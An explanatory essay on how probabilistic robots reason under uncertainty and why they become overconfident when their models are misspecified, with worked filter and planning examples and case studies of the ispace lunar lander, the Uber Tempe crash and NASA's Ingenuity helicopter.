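# How robots should act when their models of uncertainty are wrong

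## How a probabilistic robot makes decisions and what it assumes

A probabilistic robot chooses its actions by calculating with probabilities because its sensors are noisy and cover only part of the scene, its wheels slip, and the people around it act unpredictably. It holds a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given what it has sensed and done so far, rather than a single best guess at where everything is. Roboticists call this distribution the robot's *belief*. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) surveys its use in indoor navigation, autonomous driving, target search, grasping, work alongside people and the coordination of robot teams.

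To calculate probabilities, a robot needs numerical assumptions about how far its range sensor tends to err, how much its wheels slip and how pedestrians move. These assumptions make up its *uncertainty model*, and the designer settles most of them before the robot first moves. Every probability the robot later computes, including the probability that it is about to hit someone, depends on them.

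### From a sensor reading to an action

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's operation as a loop of seeing, thinking and acting, in which each action affects what the robot senses next. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a delivery robot rolling down an office corridor goes through one turn of this loop as a pedestrian walks toward it.

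The designer has allowed the pedestrian two behaviours: walking straight on, or cutting across the robot's path to reach a door. Going by earlier traffic, the robot starts with 80% on the first and 20% on the second. Then the camera shows the pedestrian ten centimetres closer to the robot's side. In the uncertainty model, a person heading for the door produces such a drift 60% of the time, and a person walking straight, who merely sways, 10% of the time. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

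new belief in a state = (probability of the reading in that state × old belief in that state) ÷ (the same product, summed over all states)

The product is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for crossing and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for walking straight. Dividing 0.12 by the total of 0.20 gives a 60% probability that the pedestrian will cross, three times what it was before the small sidestep.

Because people and robots move, the robot makes a prediction before each correction of this kind. It shifts its belief forward by the expected motion and spreads it out to allow for slip. Gammelli and colleagues present this routine of predicting and then correcting as the Bayes filter. The filter needs no record of the past because it also assumes the Markov property, which means that the present state already contains everything that bears on the future.

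Next the robot predicts where each action would lead. Suppose that at full speed it would have a 4% chance of hitting a crossing pedestrian and a 0.1% chance of hitting one walking straight. At a crawl, the chances are 1% and practically zero. Full speed delivers the parcel sooner, so the robot would always choose it if only delivery time mattered. But the robot also follows a *chance constraint*, a planning rule that keeps the computed probability of a bad event below a fixed limit, here 1%. Before the sidestep, the risk at full speed was 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or 0.88%, which was within the limit. Afterwards it is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 0.1%, or 2.44%, which is over the limit. The risk at a crawl is 0.6%, so the robot slows down.

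A limit of zero on collision probability would rule out every path because, as *Probabilistic Collision Constraint for Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2021) points out, a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) gives both the robot and the obstacle some probability of being anywhere. Planners also differ in what the limit covers. *Anticipatory Navigation in Crowds by Probabilistic Prediction of Pedestrian Future Movements* (2020) applies it at each moment and counts a collision as soon as the probability of contact with any pedestrian exceeds the limit. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) applies one limit to the whole trajectory. The choice matters because a 1% limit at each of twenty steps guarantees only that the risk over the whole path is at most 20%.

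### The Kalman filter and the partially observable Markov decision process

Two behaviours make for easy sums. Positions and speeds vary continuously, however, and the exact update then calls for integrals that a robot can rarely compute. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, gets round them by keeping the belief as a mean and a variance (with several variables, a vector and a matrix). In one dimension, with a sensor that measures position, the correction is:

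new mean = predicted mean + K × (reading − predicted mean), where K = predicted variance ÷ (predicted variance + sensor variance)

The new variance is the predicted variance times 1 − K. The more precise the sensor, the larger K is and the further the estimate moves from the prediction toward the reading. Gammelli and colleagues give figures for a robot in a hallway that would also suit the delivery robot. It starts near the 2-metre mark and commands a move of half a metre forward, with a standard deviation of 10 cm for slip and 5 cm for the range sensor. Ignoring the small spread in its starting position, the predicted mean is 2.5 m and K is 0.8. If the range sensor then places the robot at 2.6 m, the mean moves to 2.58 m and the standard deviation falls from 10 cm to about 4.5 cm. The new standard deviation depends only on the two noise settings and would be the same for any reading.

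A filter only tracks the world. For choosing actions over many steps, roboticists use the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is a formal description of a task: the possible states, actions and observations, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action, the probability of each observation given the state, and a reward for every action in every state. Its central formula gives the worth of a belief:

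value of a belief = the largest, over all actions, of (expected reward now + discount × average value of the beliefs that may follow)

The average covers the observations the robot might receive, weighted by their probabilities, and the discount makes later rewards count for less. Because the formula includes later beliefs, it accounts for the value of gathering information. Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with the Tiger problem, in which one door hides a treasure with a reward of 10 and another hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. Listening subtracts 1 from the reward and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door immediately has an expected reward of −45. After one listen, opening the indicated door still has an expected reward of −6.5. After two listens that agree, the indicated door is 97% likely to be correct and opening it has an expected reward of +6.7, more than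 the 2 subtracted for listening. The delivery robot has a similar reason to slow down, because moving at a crawl gives it another look at the pedestrian before it must commit itself. Lauri and colleagues describe a car that slows down at an intersection without signals, losing time at first in order to cross sooner overall.

### What the designer has fixed

The Kalman filter has a famous guarantee: no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error. Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023), in *Optimization or Architecture*, set out the conditions. The designer must know the equations of motion and sensing, and these must be linear; the noise must come from the same distribution at every moment, independently of the noise at every other; and the designer must know the size of that noise and the distribution of starting states. A planner adds assumptions about other people. For the delivery robot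 the list reads:

1. The shape of the noise. Errors average out to zero and follow a bell curve.
2. The size of the noise, such as the 10 cm for slip, and along with it the probabilities of listed events, such as the 60% and 10% for the sidestep.
3. The independence of errors. A bad reading now makes a bad reading a moment later no more likely, and the camera's mistakes have nothing to do with the range sensor's.
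4. The list of possible states and behaviours. Pedestrians walk straight or they cross.
5. The constancy of all this over time.

*OF-VO* (2020), on navigation among pedestrians with commodity sensors, states its version of the fourth item, that nobody near the robot changes velocity greatly or suddenly and nobody deliberately runs into it from behind. These assumptions are reasonable for adults in an office, but a child playing tag breaks both. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* assumes in its simulations that the distribution of pedestrian motion is known, so that the planner can be judged separately from prediction errors. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023), which includes a run on a real robot with two pedestrians crossing its road, leaves biased predictions to future work.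 Leaving out prediction errors is a sensible way to test a planner, but the resulting safety levels hold only if the robot's pedestrian model is right.

Engineers or the robot itself can use data to revise some items on the list. The size of the noise is the easiest to revise. *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning* (2021) describes how engineers usually measure the sensor's noise in the laboratory, hold it fixed, and adjust the motion noise until the filter performs best. A robot can also relearn the probabilities of listed events while it works. Lauri and colleagues cite an indoor robot by Koenig and Simmons that updated its models of map, sensors and motors from its own record of actions and observations. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) treats a harder case, in which a robot has learned from fifty simulated missions that a certain change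 in visibility has probability 0.3, and muddy water then raises the probability to 0.8. The method detects the conflict with past data and widens its bounds on the estimate.

The robot cannot correct the other assumptions, because it holds no quantity that represents them. Changing the variance cannot give a bell curve two humps or remove a constant offset from a sensor. Nor can it correct a false assumption of independence. Suppose the camera shows a second sidestep like the first, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of crossing from 60% to 90%. If a loose camera mount produced both apparent sidesteps, the second added no information, and the probability should have stayed at 60%. The same problem occurs between components. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) observes that one misidentified object can corrupt the task description, the input to a skill and the updated picture of the scene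 together. Their agreement may then reflect a shared mistake, and multiplying their confidences as though they were independent is unjustified.

The list of behaviours is the most rigid item. Suppose the pedestrian stops and kneels to pick up some keys. Kneeling had a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so no amount of footage can raise it. The robot will go on dividing 100% between walking straight and crossing. The revisions just described also depend on constancy, because estimating a noise level from a thousand readings means assuming that it was the same for all of them. But wheels wear, and a sensor that has been knocked may no longer behave as it did when the engineers measured it.

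Getting the revisable items right does not always make up for errors in the other assumptions, as Greenberg and colleagues found in a radar-tracking problem. They simplified the problem until the simulated targets flew at constant velocity and the radar had a kind of noise that no physical radar has. One of the filter's conditions still failed, because the sensor equation depended on the target's unknown position. Under such failures, the true size of the noise is no longer the best setting for the filter, and in some of their experiments, estimating it from more data made the tracking worse.

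A designer can make a fixed assumption revisable. For example, someone who suspects the camera mount is inaccurate can add "camera offset" to the list of states, and the robot will estimate it along with the others. The enlarged model still has fixed assumptions, such as that the offset changes slowly.

### Chance, lack of knowledge, and error

Robots face two kinds of uncertainty that a single probability can fail to distinguish. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a car. If a driver applies the same force to the accelerator many times, the car reaches a slightly different speed each time because of small effects that nobody can measure well enough to predict. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, or chance in the world, and more data will not remove it. If the engineers know only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, their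 uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and weighing the car more accurately reduces it. In the corridor, the sway in a pedestrian's walk is aleatoric, while uncertainty about the pedestrian's usual walking speed is epistemic, because the robot could learn that speed by watching.

If the car is loaded with 400 kg of bricks, its mass lies outside the stated range, and any calculation confined to that range is wrong however carefully the robot performs it. This is a *model violation*, meaning that the real process is not one that the uncertainty model describes. Statisticians call it misspecification. The designer's ignorance of the bricks is also a lack of knowledge, but the robot's calculations do not represent it. They include doubt about masses between 950 and 1,050 kg and none about the range itself, so the robot can allow for an unknown mass within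 the range but will take no precaution against one outside it. More data may make matters worse by making the robot more confident in whichever wrong mass within the range best fits the data.

The terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" can mislead because their meanings differ between papers. Senanayake (2024), in *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI*, uses "known unknowns" for chance and "unknown unknowns" for lack of knowledge in general. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* uses "known unknown" for muddy water that the robot can detect and learn from, and treats "unknown unknowns" as a separate case.

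### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many recent robots use none of the formulas above. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a large neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot actions. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) describes how imitation learning trains such a model: engineers collect demonstrations and adjust the network until the demonstrated actions are as probable as possible, given what the robot had observed and been asked to do. Nobody enters a sensor variance or a list of pedestrian behaviours, but this method assumes that the situations the robot meets in use will resemble those in the demonstrations. That assumption is implicit in the data, where it is harder to inspect than in a matrix of variances. The paper adds that robots often lack any explicit mechanism for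 maintaining a belief about what they cannot observe.

Small departures from the training data can substantially reduce a robot's performance. *HAF-VLA* (2026) reports that moving the target table by 30 cm lowered the task score of π0.5, a 2025 model from the company Physical Intelligence, from 70% to 40%, while the paper's own system lost 13.3 points. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) altered the camera, lighting, background and sensor noise in simulated tasks. Two established models, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, lost an average of 37.6 and 52.3 points. The paper's own model lost 12.5, though it had scored lower than both on the unaltered scenes. Both comparisons come from researchers presenting a rival system, so the gaps between systems call for some caution, but that interest is less likely to explain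 why the researchers' own systems also lost points. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reports that in homes, such shifts often lead robots to confuse objects, collide with things unintentionally and fail to grasp objects.

A related family of models predicts future video as part of choosing an action, but these predictions can be unreliable in unfamiliar scenes. *ST-WAM* (2026) found that the predicted images then drift back toward the content of the training scenes. If a corridor is repainted after training, such a robot may plan as if it still had the old paint. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) offers a benchmark of long household tasks to help separate such causes of failure. It changes one factor at a time, at several levels of severity, and compares each altered run with a matching unaltered one.

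Benchmarks of this sort can measure the damage only from changes that somebody thought to include. The pedestrian in the corridor may do something that is missing from both the benchmark and the designer's list, and the robot must still choose a speed. What should it do when the fixed part of its model is wrong?

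## Why robots become overconfident when their assumptions fail

A robot with a wrong model could still behave sensibly if its estimated uncertainty grew with its errors, because it would slow down or take another look. In practice, the estimate often stays small as the errors grow. Such a robot is *overconfident*, meaning that it underestimates its error or risk. Overconfidence has causes in different parts of the software, from the filter that tracks the robot's position to the planner that picks its path, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

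### A variance that does not depend on the readings

A Kalman filter's variance depends only on its noise settings, so an absurd reading produces the same variance as a plausible one. If the range sensor had placed the robot in the hallway at 26 m instead of 2.6 m, the mean would have jumped to 21.3 m, and the standard deviation would still have been about 4.5 cm. A person would suspect a fault, but the filter's equations don't allow for one. They take the size of the noise as known, so they treat a large gap between the predicted and actual readings as chance.

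The harm grows with the number of readings. Suppose a robot stands still in a corridor and takes 100 readings of its sideways position. Its designer assumed that the readings have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average of 100 readings would have a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √100, or 0.1 m, and the filter calculates the same figure.

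But the sensor also has an offset that the model leaves out. The offset varies from one robot to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, but it is the same in all 100 readings, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The variances of the two errors add, so the true standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.5²), or about 0.51 m, which is about five times the computed one.

If an obstacle is 0.4 m to one side, the robot will hit it when its position is off by more than 0.4 m in that direction. By the computed figures, that would take an error of four standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.003%, so a robot with a 1% chance constraint would drive on. In fact, 0.4 m is only 0.78 of the actual standard deviation, and the probability of a collision is about 22%.

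| Readings | Computed error | True error | Computed risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1.12 m | 34% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.50 m | 0.71 m | 21% | 29% |
| 25 | 0.20 m | 0.54 m | 2.3% | 23% |
| 100 | 0.10 m | 0.51 m | 0.003% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 m | 0.50 m | practically zero | 21% |

With a single reading, the model is nearly right and the robot stays cautious. If its sensor delivers 30 readings a second, the robot goes from the case in the table's first row to the case in the fourth in a little over three seconds.

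The robot can't detect the offset from these readings alone, because they scatter around their own average by 1 m, just as the designer assumed. Even statistical tests of the filter's errors would miss it unless the robot had another sensor to compare with. Trials on one robot could also miss the problem, because the 22% is an average over robots. Roughly one in five has an offset large enough to make it hit the obstacle on most attempts, while the others usually get past.

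A variance can also come out too small when every noise setting is right. Sensor equations are often curved, and the usual remedy, the extended Kalman filter, replaces each curve with a straight line drawn at the current best estimate. This causes trouble when a robot has to build a map and find its place on it at the same time. Suppose that the robot knows where it stands but is slightly unsure which way it faces, and that its camera measures the angle to a landmark about 10 m ahead. If the landmark lies a little further left than the robot has estimated, the angle changes exactly as it would if the robot faced a little further right. From one spot, no number of looks can separate the two errors. In the filter's straight-line version, the first look gives

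change in angle = sideways error of the landmark ÷ 10 − heading error

Then a range reading moves the estimated distance to 9.8 m, and the second look gives the same equation with 9.8 in place of 10. The filter now has two different equations in two unknowns, which it can solve. It therefore extracts information about the heading that the camera never supplied, and lowers its heading variance. Each look lowers the variance only a little, but it can keep falling while the robot stands still. Roboticists call a filter *inconsistent* when its actual errors are larger than its variance implies.

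### Discarding the readings that disagree

Many filters would discard a reading of 26 m, using a rule that engineers call a *gate*. The filter compares each reading with its prediction and rejects the reading if the gap is more than, say, three times the standard deviation that the model gives for such gaps. If the model is right, the gate rejects only about 0.3% of good readings, and it protects the estimate from glitches such as a reflection off a glass door.

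A large gap between a reading and the prediction can mean that either one is wrong, but a gate always rejects the reading. When the prediction is wrong, the gate discards the evidence that would have corrected it. The next prediction then starts from the uncorrected estimate, so the gate rejects the next good reading too.

How soon the filter recovers depends on how fast its variance grows while it is rejecting readings. Suppose somebody shoves the hallway robot half a metre along the corridor. With the earlier settings of 10 cm for slip and 5 cm for the sensor, the gate admits gaps of up to 34 cm after the first move, 45 cm after the second and 54 cm after the third, so the filter rejects two good readings and accepts the next. If the designer had trusted the wheels more and set the slip to 1 cm, the gate would start at 15 cm and widen so slowly that the filter would reject 252 good readings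 in a row. The robot would travel 126 metres with a wrong position estimate.

The Tokyo company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 because of a gate of this kind. According to ispace (2023), the descent began about 100 km above the surface and went to plan until shortly before touchdown. On the way to the landing site, the lander flew over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and its measured altitude rose sharply. The measurement differed from the lander's own estimate by more than the software allowed, so the software classed the sensor as faulty and blocked its altitude data from then on.

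The lander completed its planned braking. It was upright and moving at less than 1 m/s, and its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 km above the ground. At that speed, reaching the ground would have taken well over an hour. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, and ispace believes it then fell.

ispace had included the gate to keep the lander stable if an altitude sensor failed. The threshold depended on the terrain the lander would cross, and ispace changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021. The company concedes that its simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the route. It calls the software's error the most likely cause, not a proven one. ispace has an interest in how the failure is explained, but it blames its own design and testing, so there is little reason to suspect bias in its favor.

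A glitch usually passes, but beyond a cliff such as a crater rim, a working altimeter keeps giving smooth readings that are consistent with each other and all disagree with the estimate by a similar amount. A gate that tests each reading separately doesn't use this pattern. The pattern would not have shown whether the cause was a cliff or a faulty sensor, since a damaged sensor can also be wrong by a constant amount, but it would have been a reason to keep considering both explanations.

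### Settling on the least bad explanation

Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that the designer left off the list. Robert Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, belief concentrates on a limited set of the listed hypotheses as data accumulate, even when none of them is correct. If that set contains only one hypothesis, the robot becomes almost certain of something false.

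The surviving entries are those closest to the truth by a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum, over all outcomes, of (true probability of the outcome) × ln(true probability ÷ probability under the entry)

*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) restates the result for engineers. Belief concentrates on the candidate that gives the actual data the highest log-probability on average. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that the same concentration occurs in models whose unknowns no finite list of numbers can describe, so a richer model has the same problem if it still leaves out the truth.

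The delivery robot from the previous section shows how this happens. Its list has two entries. A pedestrian who is crossing drifts toward the robot in 60% of glimpses, and one who is walking straight does so in 10%. Suppose the pedestrian is actually a child kicking a ball, who drifts toward the robot in 25% of glimpses and may dart anywhere. Each drift multiplies the odds of crossing by 6, and each glimpse without one divides them by 2.25. The robot starts with a prior of 80% for walking straight. After 40 glimpses with 10 drifts, it calculates odds of about 2,400 to 1 that the child is walking straight. It then computes a risk of about 0.1% at full speed and does not slow down.

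Neither entry describes the child. Bayes' rule favors walking straight because its divergence from the truth is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for crossing. A person walking straight would drift ten or more times in 40 glimpses only about once in 200 times, which is a good reason to doubt the whole list. But Bayes' rule only compares the entries with one another, even if they all fit badly.

If two wrong entries are equally close to the truth, the belief may never settle, as in an example Berk gives. In the corridor, this would happen with a child who drifted toward the robot in about 31% of glimpses. Over 100 glimpses, the number of drifts is commonly four or five above or below average by chance, and each extra or missing drift changes the odds by a factor of 13.5. The robot would therefore spend most of its time nearly certain, first of one wrong explanation and then of the other.

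*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), a paper on learning in economics, states the theorem only for "exogenous" learning, in which the learner's actions do not affect the data, whereas a robot's actions often affect what it observes. If a robot assumes that people will get out of its way and drives accordingly, people will jump aside, and the robot will collect evidence that it was right. Which wrong explanation the robot settles on can then depend on how it behaves.

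A missing explanation can contribute to a fatal crash, as it did in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo controlled by the company's experimental driving system, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

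Uber's system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It then predicted each object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its category, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" category and treated them as static. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from observed velocities and only while it still classified the person as a pedestrian. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

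| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the next lane, or static |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

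The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of her previous positions. Those positions would have shown that she was moving across the road, even without the correct label.

Berk's theorem fits this case only loosely, because the labels kept switching instead of settling and the NTSB does not describe the classifier as Bayesian. But as in the theorem, the system always had a best available explanation, and until 1.5 seconds before impact none of those explanations put her even partly in the car's path. The system then classified her as a static object and planned to steer around her. It did not predict that she would be fully in the way until 1.2 seconds before impact. With a category for unidentified moving objects, the system would not have needed a correct label. After the crash,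 Uber changed the system so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes.

The missing explanation was one of several causes of the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and its own system suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, as a precaution against false alarms. Still, the time lost to wrong predictions mattered. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was nearly 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds beforehand. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

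### Ground with nothing to track

Even a sensor that works perfectly may have nothing to measure. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter used a downward-facing camera to estimate its speed over the Martian ground. As IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* explains, the camera took 30 pictures a second, and software picked out distinctive features and compared them from one picture to the next.

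This method assumes that the ground has distinctive features. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had designed the system for no more than five flights over flat, pebbly terrain, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). Ingenuity made 72 flights in almost three years. By the last, on 18 January 2024, it had reached a region of steep sand ripples with very few features to track.

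That flight was a short hop to a height of 12 metres. About 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation system could no longer find enough features, and by 32 seconds the helicopter was back on the ground. Photographs indicate that it was moving sideways at high speed when it touched down. The investigators think it most likely hit the slope of a ripple and tilted so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped.

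An aircraft that cannot measure its speed directly has to calculate it by adding up accelerations, so small errors grow over time. On Mars, a hypothetical error of 1.5 degrees in the estimated tilt has the same effect as a false acceleration of about 0.1 m/s², which would produce a speed error of 1.2 m/s over 12 seconds. Ingenuity's landing gear could withstand about 0.5 m/s sideways, according to figures in SpaceNews, so an error this small could have been enough to exceed that limit.

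Assuming the ground is flat could add another error. A camera measures only angles, so the software calculates speed in metres per second by multiplying a pebble's apparent motion by the camera's height above the ground. If the ground rises from 12 metres below the camera to 10 metres below and the software still uses 12, the calculated speed is 20% too high.

There had been warnings. JPL's engineers told SpaceNews that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, though its performance was still within past experience. On Flight 71, the same difficulty forced an emergency landing at about 2.5 m/s sideways, five times what the designers had allowed for, but the helicopter appeared to be undamaged. Flight 72 was a hop to work out the helicopter's location after that landing. The many earlier successes had been over pebbly ground, so they were little evidence of how well the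 system would work over sand.

The investigators had no black box and only limited data. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that several scenarios were viable, and he did not rule out fatigue in the blades or unseen damage from Flight 71. The investigators' explanation is also that the software lacked information, which would hold even if the software had estimated its own error correctly. With an accurate, rapidly growing variance, the helicopter would still have been above a slope with no better place to land, and knowing that it is uncertain helps a robot only if it can still do something safe.

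### Searching for the lowest computed risk

Even if a robot's risk estimates are right on average, its estimate for the plan it chooses will tend to be too low. Suppose a planner has ten routes to choose from, each with a true risk of 2%. It independently estimates each route's risk as 1%, 2% or 3%, with equal probability, so its errors average out to zero. But the planner takes the route with the lowest estimate, and there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten estimates is 1%. The robot therefore nearly always takes a route with a 2% risk that it has estimated at 1%, and a chance constraint of 1% does not stop it.

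A planner that picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk tends to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the planner compares more plans. If the errors follow a bell curve and all plans are equally risky, the lowest of 10 estimates falls on average 1.5 standard deviations below the true risk, and the lowest of 1,000 falls 3.2 below. In this situation, a faster computer that examines more plans will underestimate the risk by more. The effect shrinks when the plans differ greatly in their true risk, because the planner then mostly picks plans that really are safer.

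Jaime Fernández Fisac, a roboticist at Princeton, argues in Princeton Engineering's *To guarantee safety, these robots dance the bolero* that no amount of data will close the gap between a model and the world, and that the gap will show up "at the least convenient time". The optimizer's curse is one reason to expect such bad timing. If a traffic model leaves out the possibility of a car turning right, the computed risk will be low in the space the car would turn into, and a planner searching for room will tend to use that space.

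Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, examined how errors in such predictions affect a planner. Their planner follows a reference route and keeps out of a zone around every other road user. To draw the zone, it takes an ellipse that should contain the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability and enlarges it by the dimensions of the two vehicles. The researchers kept the zone no larger than the guarantee required, so that any problems would come from the predictions rather than a crude safety margin.

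They supplied this planner with predictions from two neural networks built around the same core, HAICU and Trajectron++. Unlike Trajectron++, HAICU also takes in *class uncertainty*, the perception system's uncertainty about whether an object is, say, a pedestrian or a cyclist. A third, simple predictor assumed that all road users would keep a constant velocity. After training the networks on a dataset that includes class probabilities, the researchers ran all three predictors in simulated traffic from nuPlan, a benchmark for automated driving. The other road users reacted to the car, so its decisions affected the situations it faced next.

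With an eight-second planning horizon, the planner's overall driving score was 0.79 with HAICU, 0.72 with constant velocity and 0.55 with Trajectron++, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. The average time to collision, a measure of how much room the car left, was 2.5, 1.7 and 1.2 seconds respectively, though these figures are noisier. With a three-second horizon, the scores were closer, at 0.72, 0.70 and 0.64, and the car with Trajectron++ made the most progress along its route. Shah and colleagues attribute that progress to risks the predictor missed. In one scene, Trajectron++ did not predict that a car behind might turn right, so the planner's keep-out zones were in the wrong places. We would expect this pattern from the optimizer's curse, although a single scene is only an illustration.

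The study is weaker evidence about class uncertainty than its title suggests. The nuPlan data contain no class probabilities, so HAICU ran in the driving tests without the input that distinguishes it. Both networks were underconfident overall. At eight seconds, they tied on a standard measure of *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. HAICU's typical position errors were larger, at 5.7 m compared with 4.7 m for the other network.

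Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's advantage to a better log score, which reflects how much probability a predictor gave to what actually happened. HAICU scored 1.95 and Trajectron++ 3.29, where lower is better. But the planner drove better with the constant-velocity predictor, which scored 1,720, than with Trajectron++, so the log score cannot be the whole explanation. The results suggest that the same planner can drive well or badly depending on where its predictions put the probability. The experiment does not measure how much overconfidence in particular worsens driving.

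The testing method seems to matter. *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Toyota Research Institute (TRI), 2024) summarises an earlier comparison of the same two networks, which found only minor differences between the resulting motion plans, even though one network's predictions were measurably better. Shah and colleagues point out that such open-loop tests put the car back on the recorded path at every step, so a slightly wrong decision cannot lead to a worse one.

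### When padding the noise works

Engineers can easily remedy much of this by entering a larger noise figure than they measured. This often works even against errors that are not noise. Suppose that a worn wheel makes the hallway robot fall 10 cm short on every half-metre move, but the model includes only random slip of 10 cm, not a constant shortfall. Once the filter has settled, its estimate runs about 2 cm ahead of the robot. If the designer doubles the assumed slip to 20 cm, the filter gives more weight to the range sensor and the error drops to 0.6 cm. More assumed slip also widens the gate, so the robot that was shoved along the corridor recovered after two lost readings with the larger assumed slip, compared with 252 with the smaller.

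Extra uncertainty has to be added to the right part of the model. If the designer leaves the slip alone and raises the assumed sensor noise from 5 cm to 20 cm, the filter gives more weight to its faulty prediction. The estimate then runs about 16 cm ahead of the robot, which is more than the filter's new standard deviation of 12.5 cm. This intended precaution makes the error more than seven times larger, and the wider variance does not make up for it.

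Padding the assumed sensor noise also fails against the shared offset, because averaging reduces independent noise of any size but leaves the offset unchanged. To make the computed error correct after 100 readings, the designer would have to assume a sensor noise of 5.1 m instead of 1 m. After one reading, the robot would then compute an error of 5.1 m when the true one is 1.1 m, and might not move. After 10,000 readings, it would compute 5 cm when the true error is 50 cm. Adding the offset to the model, with its standard deviation of 0.5 m, gives the correct error in every row of the table, but the designer can do this only after thinking of the offset.

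When a robot's list of explanations is incomplete, the equivalent of padding is to give each observation less weight. If every glimpse of the child in the corridor counted for half as much, the robot would need about twice as many glimpses to become equally certain that the child was walking straight. This delays the overconfidence, which may be enough if the encounter is short, but with enough glimpses the robot would still become certain of the same wrong answer.

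Engineers who work with neural networks use a similar correction called temperature scaling, which lowers all of a network's confidence scores using one common factor. Eren Aydemir, who leads perception development at the truck maker Ford Otosan, said at a workshop that such networks tend to be overconfident in difficult scenes such as fog or poor light, and that the overall gain from temperature scaling was "quite limited" (USC Viterbi, *When Self-Driving Trucks Don't Know What They Don't Know*, 2025). Because the factor is the same for all images, lowering the confidence in foggy scenes also lowers it in clear ones, where it may have been right.

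Shah and colleagues tested padding by multiplying the variances of the predicted positions by factors from a quarter to five before passing them to the planner. With the predictor HAICU, the driving score was 0.73 at the original setting, 0.77 when they cut the variances to a third and 0.64 when they multiplied them by five. This makes sense if the predictor was already underconfident, since wider zones closed off road that was actually free. The larger variances also didn't clearly improve safety. The average time to collision was 3.2 seconds at the original setting and 1.8 to 2.4 seconds at every larger one, with wide margins of error.

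With Trajectron++, the score never rose above 0.58, and it fell to 0.47 at five times the original variance. Scaling the variance changes the size of the zones but not their centres. If the predictor has missed a right turn, a moderately larger zone around the wrong position may still not reach the turning car, and one large enough to reach it would block much of the road. Robust control instead plans against an explicit set of possible models, which can include one in which the car turns.

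## Ways to represent uncertainty about the uncertainty itself

Before a robot can plan against several possible models, its designer needs a way to represent uncertainty about which one is right. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that can't, now called Knightian uncertainty. A robot whose wheel has slipped on 2,000 of 10,000 similar moves faces something close to a risk. The same robot on its first wet floor has no such record, so any slip probability its designer enters is partly a guess. Doubt about that probability is *second-order uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which probability model is right rather than about what will happen under a given model.

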